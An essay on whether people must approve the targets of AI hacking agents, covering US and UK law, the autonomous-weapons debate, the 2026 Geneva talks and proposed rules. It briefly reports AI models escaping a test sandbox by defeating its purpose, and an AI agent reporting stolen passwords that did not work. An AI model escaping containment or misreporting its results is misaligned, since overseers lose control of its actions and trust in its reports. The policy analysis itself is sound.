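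The 2023 version still appears to be in force in December 2026. Even if the exclusion were deleted, a person would not have to approve each target, because "appropriate" human judgment does not require it. The Pentagon can approve a weapon that selects its own targets, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition. Some weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt from the senior review, so an agent that only disabled computers might qualify.

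Congress has considered several changes, mostly with physical weapons in mind. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, comes close to a human-control rule. It would require a designated commander's review before a weapon used force against previously unauthorized targets or materially expanded its set of targets. A weapon could not widen its own limits on actions, targets, place or time without explicit human authorization. But section 10 exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from these requirements, in words almost identical to the directive's. The exemption does not cover the bill's reporting section, so the Pentagon would have to tell Congress how effective human oversight had been in significant operations that used AI. Those apparently include hacking operations, even though the bill would not require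 such oversight for them.

Mark Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, has no cyber exemption, but it defines the use of force as "kinetic". Its central duty, to let commanders exercise ultimate responsibility over the use of force, would therefore not apply to an agent that deleted a power company's data. The bill would also create a central record of incidents and near misses involving any of the Pentagon's "artificial intelligence capabilities", so if an agent strayed into the wrong network, the incident might at least have to be recorded.

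The Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of these ideas in its annual defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), in a section on human oversight of the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee mainly followed a different bill, by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but took substantial portions from Kelly's. The section would write the directive's human-judgment standard and review process into law, and require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. If the committee also adopted Kelly's definition of force, the standard would still not cover most hacking.

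Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to AI that helps plan operations or develop targets. That would cover software that only recommends what to strike, but the published summary ties the extension to "the employment of force", so it is uncertain whether it would apply to hacking. BillTrack50 (2026) records that a motion to take up the Senate bill was withdrawn on 23 July, and neither version had become law by early December.

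### Who has to approve a cyber operation

American cyber operations need human approval, but under rules that are separate from the weapons directive and largely secret. A 2012 directive by President Obama, which leaked the following year, required the president's specific approval for operations reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as loss of life or serious damage to foreign relations. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which allows the president to delegate authority for certain operations to the secretary of defense. The aim was to speed up decisions that had required agreement among several departments. Because most of the memorandum is classified, outsiders do not know how specific an approval has to be, for example whether it must name one server or can cover a campaign against a whole intelligence service.

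By statute, the defense secretary conducts military cyber operations "when appropriately authorized to do so". Covert action, meaning activity intended to influence events abroad without revealing the US role, normally requires a written finding by the president. But in 2018 Congress classified clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from that requirement. Activities whose main purpose is to collect intelligence are also exempt, so the president need not sign a finding each time the NSA hacks a foreign ministry.

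Congress mostly learns of military operations afterward. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation. An operation outside acknowledged hostilities can count as sensitive if officials rate its collateral effects, or its probability of provoking political retaliation, as medium or high. Officials can make these estimates more easily when a team has planned its route through a known network. If an agent chooses the route itself, officials may rate the operation as low-risk and not report it, and the agent may then go somewhere they had not considered.

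Deeks worries that autonomous cyber tools could bring states close to conflict before legislatures know about it. She also expects defence ministries to gain influence within governments while foreign, intelligence and justice ministries lose it. Her proposed remedies include laws that limit how the executive develops and uses such tools, and having civilian officials from several agencies help write the rules for them. The second is probably more practical, because officials can help set an agent's limits beforehand even if they could never keep up with it during an operation.

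Britain publishes more of its approval rules. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a secretary of state, in practice usually the foreign secretary, can authorize GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to do things abroad that would otherwise be unlawful under British law. The authorization normally lasts up to six months. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a warrant for some hacking to obtain information, particularly where there is a link to the British Isles. A minister issues the warrant, but a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve it first, except in urgent cases.

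British law thus requires a decision by an identified, responsible person, and sometimes by two, but it does not always require them to choose the target. An authorization under the 1994 act can cover a particular act, acts of a specified description, or whatever is done in the course of a specified operation. A minister could approve the disruption of servers used by a named hacking group and leave GCHQ's staff to find the servers. The act was written with human staff in mind, but that wording would not prevent them from giving the job to an AI agent.

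## What the autonomous weapons debate offers, and where the comparison fails

A British minister can approve a cyber operation without choosing the servers it will disrupt. The debate on autonomous weapon systems also centres on how specific a human decision has to be. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued about the question since 2013, and anyone writing a rule for hacking agents can borrow some of their definitions and draft limits. But the debate has mostly been about missiles and drones, which armies use in war and which do their damage quickly and in the open.

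### Meaningful human control and its versions

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had said that humans would control its weapons, and Article 36 wanted it to explain what that control would consist of. The group proposed meaningful human control over each attack.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, a founder of Article 36, developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. In their view, a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not in control. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to judge and intervene, and a person accountable for the result. They also wanted a person to judge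 each attack deliberately, because otherwise a commander could describe a month of strikes across a region as one attack and consider its lawfulness only once.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), and a system can meet both without anyone approving its actions at the time. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" means that its actions lead back to at least one person who understood what it could do and recognized their responsibility for it. An agent in a trade ministry's network would meet the tracking condition if it found that the next server also held a clinic's patient records and turned back because the officers who sent it would want it to, even if they were asleep.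 The models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in 2026 failed the tracking condition, because they pursued the test task in a way that defeated the purpose of the sandbox. Tracking is a good aim for designers but hard to use as a legal test, because it depends on what an agent would do in situations nobody has seen yet.

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof describes how armed forces choose targets in practice. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb may never see what it hits. Other people have already picked the target, checked it against intelligence, estimated the civilian harm and chosen the weapon. Someone who examined only the last step would conclude that humans had little control over an ordinary airstrike, so Ekelhof looks for control across the whole targeting process. Her approach fits intelligence services well, because their officials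 weigh a target long before anyone tries to break in. The risk is that many people each contribute a little and nobody decides to enter a particular network.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that the level of human control required should depend on the weapon and how it is used. They say human control should catch malfunctions, ensure that somebody is accountable, and leave life-and-death decisions to moral agents. By default, they want a person to choose the targets. They allow looser control as an exception, for example in a system that shoots down incoming missiles, where a person may have only seconds to object and the target is not human.

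These accounts would lead to different questions about a simple case. Suppose an officer approves the trade ministry as a target on Monday, and on Thursday the agent chooses one of the ministry's mail servers and breaks in. Roff and Moyes would presumably ask whether the officer knew enough on Monday about what the agent might enter on Thursday. Ekelhof would look at the planning that led to Monday's approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the agent would have turned back for a good reason, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would ask how much harm the break-in could do.

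Roff and Moyes offer the best starting point for a rule, because an officer can apply their test before an operation and an inspector can apply it afterwards from the file. Read strictly, though, the test requires a deliberate judgment about every machine, which would be unworkable for a service that runs thirty intrusions at once. A rule would also need something like Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, so that officers focus on the machines where entry could do the most harm.

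### The Red Cross position

The ICRC has turned these ideas into proposed treaty limits. Its legal reasoning, set out in the March 2026 version of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, starts from how such a weapon finds its target. Sensors compare what they detect with a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose the particular object or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

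The ICRC concludes from this that commanders must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before they activate the weapon, for the whole area and period in which it will be active. They can do that only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people directly, and weapons whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It wants limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present. It also wants a human supervisor who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

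Read strictly, the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would rule out most hacking agents, because developers often cannot explain why an agent chose one route and not another. A rule about conduct would then become a limit on capability. The ban could also be read more leniently, because the ICRC is concerned with a weapon's effects. An agent that can reach a server in ten unpredictable ways, but can only ever switch off that one server, has fairly predictable effects. This reading depends on whether developers can build an agent that reliably stays within such a limit, and the accident at OpenAI is a reason for doubt.

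The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system also excludes a weapon that only navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already defined. An AI agent that attacks one server chosen by an officer, but finds its own way there, looks much like a missile that steers itself to fixed coordinates. The exclusion makes sense for a missile because little usually depends on its exact path, but a hacking agent's path may lead through the computers of several organizations that have nothing to do with the target.

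### Two objections to requiring human control

Some critics argue that human control can reduce compliance with the law. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's radar system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines without fear or anger could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The US government made a milder version of this argument in a working paper of 4 November 2026, writing that appropriate use of autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians (described in 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

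The objection is a good reason to give officers machine advice, but a weaker reason to remove the officers. A commander can use software that identifies aircraft better than a tired sailor and still keep the decision to fire. Machine errors can also repeat in every copy of a system at once. For hacking, there is too little evidence to show whether people or agents make better choices. In the 2025 campaign, Claude reported having passwords that did not work, so human checks were useful. But an agent might check a hundred machines for signs of medical equipment more thoroughly than any person would.

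Accuracy also matters less for hacking than for weapons. An agent that could always tell the foreign ministry's servers from the hospital's would still have no authority to decide that getting into the ministry is worth a crisis with the country concerned. That is a political judgment for which a government has to answer to its own public and to other states, even if machines identify targets better than people do.

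The other objection is that people can exercise control through design. Engineers decide what a weapon can recognize, testers find out how it behaves, and senior officials approve it, as they must under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A drone that can attack only radars is in one sense under tight human control even if nobody watches it. Stuxnet's makers controlled it in the same way.

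Control through design works best when the designers can foresee the circumstances, as Stuxnet's designers largely could. The designers of an AI agent cannot foresee, for example, that a trade ministry will move its archive to a server it shares with the telephone company. Design can still enforce a human decision, although a person still has to make it. If an officer has approved five machines, engineers can give the agent access keys that work only on those five.

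### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties can add protocols on particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. Decisions need consensus, so any state can block them. The phrase "meaningful human control" is not generally accepted there. The chair's 2025 background paper, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves governments more room to decide what is appropriate.

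From 2024 to 2026, the treaty's group of governmental experts worked on "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). It adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the elements include using the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. States should be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible, and should guard against people trusting machines too much. Under the elements, nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The ICRC complained that the experts had agreed on no prohibitions and had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law.

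A large majority of states wanted to go on to a binding treaty. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

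The United States instead proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, arguing that states could update it more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the majority steadily lost ground during the final night's bargaining. A plan to negotiate a "framework protocol" became a plan for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

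The states settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted final document leaves the instrument's legal status open. The experts will recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year, and their 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Their chair will brief the parties' meeting on 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group's report is due at the parties' 2028 meeting.

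The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), but Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. Moving from drafting elements to drafting an instrument is progress. But Russia and the United States can each still block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028, and neither has shown any sign of wanting one.

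Even a binding protocol would probably miss most state hacking, because the September elements describe systems that can cause death and concern the law of armed conflict. They also leave out cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack decide the specific target and timing. A drafter could still borrow from them, because neither Russia nor the United States blocked them. Both states refuse a treaty, but they have accepted, at least for weapons, that limits on targets, duration, area and scale are sensible ways to comply with the law. They would find it harder to call the same kinds of limit unworkable in principle for hacking agents, though they could fairly answer that intrusions are different.

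### Comparing a weapon with an intrusion

#### What counts as a target

A weapon's target is usually a physical thing in a particular place, such as a radar or a tank. In a network, targets are nested, from a whole organization down to a single account, and the level an officer approves determines how much the agent decides. Limits on types of target therefore carry over to hacking only if the rule also sets the level at which a person must choose the target.

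Target profiles are less useful for hacking. The ICRC accepts them mainly for objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships, and considers them difficult, if not impossible, to apply to objects that become military only through use. Most computers are in the second group. The ICRC's reasoning would therefore favour naming particular systems over describing a type, at least for operations that cause damage.

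#### Movement through other people's systems

The ICRC's definition leaves out autonomy in navigation, which matters little for most weapons, but this solution fails for hacking agents. A missile can fly over a telephone company's offices on its way to an airbase without affecting the company. A hacking agent that uses the company's network to reach a ministry has broken into the company. It may have stolen passwords there, left software behind or given the company's engineers reason to shut the network down. If the company is in a third country, that country's government now has a grievance too.

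The limits on area do not solve this problem either. A commander can keep a drone inside an area marked on a map, but a ministry's data may sit on rented servers in another country, and a hacking agent may not be able to tell where a machine is. The ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. This is feasible at sea or around a fixed air defence site, but almost every route on the internet runs through civilian equipment. A rule for hacking agents therefore has to treat each new organization on the route as a separate target, even if the agent is only passing through.

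#### Seconds or months

Many autonomous weapons act within seconds of finding a target, and a drone that circles while searching for one may stay in the air for hours. But an intrusion like Volt Typhoon's can last for years. An officer who approved such an operation at the start could not foresee what it would encounter in its third year. By then the hacked company may have changed owners, replaced its computers or begun running services for a hospital.

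Limits on how long a weapon can operate carry over well to hacking agents, and mines are a closer model than drones. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because they stay in place until something sets them off. Under a 1996 protocol to the same convention, anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must be built to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup mechanism that leaves almost none working after 120 days. States could likewise require an agent to shut down after a fixed period unless an officer renews its authorization. The agent would not need a message from headquarters to shut down, so the limit could in principle work even on a machine with no outside connection.

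Speed also matters less in a long hacking operation than on a ship under missile attack. A spy who has spent four months in a ministry's network can usually wait until morning for permission to enter the next one. A stolen password may expire in the meantime, but that is rarely as harmful as letting a missile through.

#### Stopping an agent and undoing the damage

Because nobody can undo an explosion, the weapons debate concentrates on the decision before the strike and on the power to call it off. The same approach works for an agent about to wipe a disk, but many other intrusions are partly reversible. Engineers can restore a deleted database from a backup, and an attacker who has locked a system can unlock it. A government cannot unlearn what it read in stolen documents, but the ministry it stole them from can still work.

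A rule for hacking agents can use these differences to decide which steps need approval, whereas weapons rules mostly cannot. But the requirement that operators be able to switch the system off needs changing. A drone that turns back before it attacks has usually done no harm, while an agent that stops halfway through altering a power company's settings may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. Its operators need a way to withdraw it safely as well as a way to stop it. Whether the harm can be reversed also depends on the victim, since a two-hour outage is a nuisance for a tax office but can kill patients in an intensive care unit.

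#### Secrecy

Spying is meant to go unnoticed and sabotage may pass for a technical fault, whereas the victims of a missile strike know they have been hit. Secrecy also makes it harder for the service running an agent to supervise it. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, but an agent hidden in a hostile network may have to stay silent for days. Constant supervision is therefore possible only in operations with a safe connection, and the others need narrower limits set at the start.

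Other countries have less to examine after an intrusion than after a missile strike. Investigators of a strike can study wreckage, interview witnesses and compare the strike with the military purpose the attacker claims. Some proposals would have weapons record their targeting decisions, and an intelligence service could keep similar records of an agent's work. But a service that denies the operation took place is unlikely to hand them over. The weapons debate offers a sound principle for internal discipline, that a named person in the chain of command must be responsible, but it offers much less help to a foreign government trying to find out whether the principle was followed.

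#### Peacetime

The comparison fails most completely in peacetime. The weapons proposals are based on international humanitarian law, mainly its rules on distinction and proportionality. In peacetime there are no lawful military targets, and the advantage a spy seeks is usually political or commercial. A trade ministry, for example, is a civilian object that no army may bomb, but it is among the most common targets of espionage.

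The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council four days after the Geneva conference was due to end. The title of her statement, *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), covers any "weapon, technology or method of war", which could include a hacking agent. But the statement concerns the conduct of hostilities, so it does not cover a break-in between countries at peace. States would need another reason to accept a human-control rule for peacetime operations. The most promising is their shared interest in avoiding crises that no government chose to start.

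### Dignity when nobody dies

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person who dies because a sensor matched a pattern suffers an additional wrong because no human considered whether that person should live. That wrong remains even if the machine chose a lawful target and a soldier would have fired too, so this argument for human control over weapons does not depend on accuracy or law.

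The argument is contested even for weapons. Like an autonomous weapon, an artillery crew shelling a distant trench does not consider each victim individually, and the victims may not have cared whether a person or a machine selected them. Defenders of the argument can answer that the crew at least knows it is killing people and can refuse. That difference seems real, but it concerns decisions to kill, and an AI agent that copies a ministry's negotiating papers is not deciding whether anyone lives or dies.

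The dignity argument gives little support to a human-control rule for ordinary espionage, even if it is extended to privacy. An agent may read thousands of personal messages while it looks for the right document, but many people would probably find it worse if a human spy read them. The intrusion itself is the main wrong, and an officer's approval would not make it respectful. The case for the rule therefore has to rest on responsibility and the risk of escalation.

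Dignity does matter for the few operations in which a life depends on what the agent does. Some are attacks on hospitals, or on heating and power in winter. Others look like plain spying, such as breaking into a phone to find out where a commander sleeps so that a drone can kill them there. The agent only copies a location, but it helps choose who dies. Even if a person later approves the strike, that person relies on the agent's choice of whom to track, so a person should also decide whom to track for this purpose.

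Operators cannot always tell beforehand that an intrusion belongs in this group. In September 2020 criminals locked the computers of Düsseldorf's university hospital, apparently by mistake, since they had addressed their ransom note to the university. An ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, and she died. The attackers handed over the key to unlock the data after the police told them they had hit a hospital. Prosecutors later concluded that they could not show the delay had caused her death.

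## The proposals made so far and the forms a rule can take

Researchers, diplomats and governments have published at least a dozen texts since 2023 that bear on hacking by AI agents, but few would require a person to choose the target. Most would instead have a state keep out of certain systems, review its agents before using them, get the legislature's consent, or take responsibility for the damage. A state could do all of that without any official approving the network its agent enters.

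### Approval by a person

The most direct proposal comes from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In Just Security in 2026, they recommended that high-risk offensive operations by highly autonomous agents should need "executive-level authorization with documented risk assessments", much as covert action does in the United States. They mean agents that could do alone what now takes tens of experienced hackers several months. The approval would cover the whole operation, so a president who approved an operation against a foreign intelligence service would have met the requirement even if the agent then chose every machine to hack. Routine espionage would probably not count as high-risk. Officials would also have to rate the risk before knowing what route the agent would take.

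The institute's other contribution, an August 2026 article in Just Security, covers a narrower case. A US presidential memorandum issued that month lets approved companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal control, and it does not exclude AI agents. The article proposes eight guardrails, none of which requires a person to approve each target. Senior officials would certify that an agent was fit for the programme, and political leaders would decide whether using it was appropriate. Congressional committees would be told of each decision, including refusals, and the reasons for it. Operators would have to be able to shut the agent down and keep tamper-proof logs. The programme would accept only targets where the benefit clearly outweighed the risk.

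Under the memorandum, companies may not attack a group that is part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. But if the intelligence agencies cannot clearly show a connection to a government, the programme treats the group as criminal and open to attack. An American company's agent could therefore hack a foreign state by mistake. A human-control rule would reverse this default, so that nobody could enter a network until a responsible person had decided that they should.

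*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a way to bring a person back in during an operation. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent keeps a running total. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask for renewed authorization. With a limit of 2, an agent whose actions each scored 0.3 would have to stop after the seventh. The total accounts for minor actions that add up to a serious one, which approving steps one at a time can miss. The method suits espionage less well, because Sahoo's example of an action that scores zero is a read-only database query. An agent could therefore read its way through a trade ministry's archive without adding to its total.

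Sahoo's framework covers military AI agents in general, and its worked example is a group of eight surveillance drones. Its only norm specific to hacking is "robust safe-states for cyber operations". A safe state is the condition a system falls back to when human control fails. A drone can return to base or power down, but Sahoo does not specify what an agent should do if it is halfway through changing a power company's settings.

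### Targets that are off limits

Governments are more comfortable with lists of forbidden targets. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) proposes that no country should use cyber means to sabotage another's critical infrastructure, including energy, transport, water and finance. Pakistan wants healthcare, energy and water to be "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict", according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The institute's researchers, writing in Just Security, would add a promise not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command, control and communications systems.

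The great advantage of a list over an approval rule is that a victim can often see the breach. The victim of a power cut, for example, doesn't need the attacker's files to know that something has hit the grid. Lists also take some decisions away from officers who might make them badly under pressure. But a list leaves an agent free to choose any target that is not on it. The Chinese wording also prohibits only sabotage. Volt Typhoon has stayed inside American infrastructure for years, and the wording would not clearly cover such a group unless it broke something.

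Scientists from China and the West, among them Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a different kind of limit at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. They stated that no AI system should be able to carry out by itself a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The words "be able to" make this a limit on capability, although people often cite it as a red line on autonomous hacking. A state would breach it by having such an agent, even if an officer approved everything the agent did. No government signed the statement. The escape of models from OpenAI's test environment in 2026 suggests that developers have already reached the limit or are close to it.

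### Review before use and consent from the legislature

The fullest set of draft obligations comes from Nayak and colleagues. Their first obligation would require every state that has joined Additional Protocol I to review any autonomous cyber weapon for possible harm to infrastructure, elections, finance, healthcare and supply chains. The review panel would include at least one independent expert on AI governance and one on humanitarian law. The state would deposit the findings with the Red Cross within 90 days of the system being ready for use.

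An independent panel would be an improvement, since Nayak and colleagues found no state that has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. But the United States, Israel, Iran and India have not joined the Protocol. The 90 days also start when the agent is ready, so a state could use it before depositing anything. And a collection of reviews of the world's hacking agents would be a very attractive target for spies. The ICRC recalls in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) that in 2022 an intruder reached the Red Cross's own records of missing people, detainees and separated families. A drafter could instead have the state keep the findings and deposit only a short certificate that the review took place.

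The second obligation would require legislative authorization, not just an executive order, before a state deployed an autonomous cyber weapon whose permitted targets included civilian ones. In peacetime this would cover almost every deployment, because targets such as a trade ministry and the law firm that advises it are civilian. A parliament could not debate each intrusion without exposing it, so it would probably pass a general law permitting a type of agent for a type of purpose. That would give the programme a democratic basis but would not change who chooses the targets.

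### Answering for the harm

Under their treaty text on responsibility, a state that authorized an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for the harm the system caused, "regardless of whether a human operator was involved in any individual targeting decision". The state could avoid responsibility by showing both that the system scored above a set threshold for human control when the state deployed it and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

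This would give states a reason to control their agents without specifying how. It would also go further than existing law in one respect, because a state is normally responsible only if it breaks an obligation, whereas under this text the harm seems to be enough. States have accepted such liability before. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, the launching state must pay for harm on the ground even if it was not at fault, and the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canadian territory in 1978. But the satellite's owner was known, whereas a cyberattack must first be traced to a state. Nayak and colleagues assume that investigators have already done this, and they leave the standard of proof to later work.

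The main rule also has a flaw that a drafter should not copy, because it covers only harm from actions "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". Suppose a minister authorizes an agent to enter a trade ministry's network, but it strays into the telephone company's and cuts off emergency calls. Because the agent acted outside its authorization, the rule may not apply, and the state would not need the defence. Existing law is stricter, since a state is responsible for what its army and intelligence services do even when they exceed their instructions. Deleting the limit would fix the flaw, and the state would then need the defence to avoid responsibility. The defence would still be generous to states, because agents that leave their programmed limits are what other states are worried about.

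Liability for harm would also have little effect on successful espionage, because it usually leaves the victim's systems working. A government could let an agent choose every ministry it broke into and never face a claim for damages.

### What governments have said

The obvious place to negotiate a rule is the UN's Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on how states behave in cyberspace. It held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, after two decades of temporary groups, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Delegates often discussed AI, but mostly its use by other people's hackers. The Dutch delegate warned that the rise of agentic AI was speeding up the development of threats and recommended carrying out the existing framework, according to the UN transcript. *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS),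 describes AI models exploiting new software flaws almost as soon as somebody discovers them. The UN's *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism* records that Chile had listed "the automation of cyber operations" among emerging challenges at an earlier meeting.

The Red Cross came closest to raising human control. Its legal adviser asked states at the July session to consider whether existing law protects people well enough from increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities, "or whether additional limits are needed" (ICRC, *Global Mechanism on ICTs*, 2026). The Red Cross proposed no limits, and its question concerned armed conflict. It has been more specific in the weapons talks, where it commented on the draft text in August and drew attention to the paragraph requiring human judgement and control and to the practical measures listed under it (ICRC, 2026).

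Both forums may fail to take up hacking agents. According to the UN transcript, New Zealand told the July session that the cyber forum should not duplicate the UN's other work on AI and should keep to building a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity. That is sensible, but the Geneva talks deal with weapons that can kill. If each group leaves hacking agents to the other, neither will discuss who approves the agents' targets.

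Texts on military AI are broader. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses and for the ability to switch systems off. It arguably covers a hacking agent run by an army, but it does not cover one run by a civilian intelligence service. A series of international summits on military AI has produced similar principles. At the most recent, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, but the United States and China did not. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has its own formula, that military AI should be "human-centered" and that states should be prudent and responsible, which could describe almost any practice.

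| Text | Main obligation or request | Does it address human approval of hacking by AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy researchers in Just Security, 2026 | Senior approval of high-risk operations; no use against nuclear command systems | Yes, for the operation as a whole |
| August 2026 article in Just Security | Certify, monitor and log agents that companies use for the government | Approval of the agent, not of each target |
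| Sahoo | Stop for renewed authorization when irreversible actions add up | Yes, but as part of a general scheme for military agents |
| Nayak and colleagues | Review, legislative consent, responsibility for harm | No; responsibility applies with or without a human decision |
| Beijing scientists' statement, 2024 | No AI able to carry out seriously harmful attacks alone | No |
| ICRC, July 2026 | Consider whether autonomous cyber capabilities need more limits | Raises the wider question, for armed conflict only |
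| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, July 2026 | No sabotage of critical infrastructure; risk testing of large AI models | No |
| EEAS, July 2026 | Hold states responsible, including for proxies | No |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Senior oversight and shutdown ability for military AI | Not specifically |
| US cyber strategy, March 2026 | Adopt agentic AI for network defence and disruption | The pledge contains no approval requirement |

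### What a promise achieves when nobody can check it

The closest existing promise concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Each government published this in its own account of the meeting, but they signed no agreement, did not define control and set up no way to check compliance. The United States had already adopted much the same policy on its own in 2022.

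The statement shows that Washington and Beijing can agree on wording about human control, which has some value. It is weak evidence that such wording changes behaviour, because neither government wanted to let a machine launch its missiles. A promise to keep humans in control of hacking would be harder to honour. An agent that does not have to wait for an officer saves a little time in every operation, so the service running it would be tempted daily to break the promise.

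The UN norms of 2015 are a harder test, since following them meant giving up something that some states wanted to do. One norm protects critical infrastructure. Five months after a group that included a Russian expert agreed on the text, hackers whom Western governments link to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Of the eleven state operations that Nayak and colleagues examined, nine came after the norms. They found that investigators had usually identified the attacker fairly well, but that there were almost no legal consequences or compensation. Some of those operations were part of the war in Ukraine, and peacetime norms were never well suited to war. Iran alleged at the July session that its infrastructure had suffered more than 100 cyberattacks a day during the fighting of February 2026, according to the UN transcript.

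Nobody can count the attacks that governments called off because of the norms, so this record does not prove that the norms had no effect. The norms also give governments a common standard to cite when they accuse each other. In July 2026 the EU described Russia's use of private hackers as contrary to the norms, and the EEAS reports that the EU imposed sanctions on people and companies involved. But such accusations start from what the victim has noticed, and a ministry that finds an intruder cannot tell whether an officer approved the intrusion.

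A 2015 agreement between the United States and China has a somewhat better record. That September, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security company FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and China was reorganizing its armed forces at the time. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The promise may have led to a year or two of restraint, helped by a credible threat of sanctions and by victims' ability to see what the hackers had taken. A promise about human approval would at best be backed by the threat of sanctions, because victims couldn't see whether a human had approved the hackers' actions.

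The remaining effect of a published commitment is on the government that makes it. Lawyers in a cyber command can refuse to approve a plan that contradicts the commitment, and new officers learn it as part of the job. This matters in a service that generally follows its own rules, but it will not restrain a government that intends to cheat.

### Treaty, declaration, matching statements or national policy

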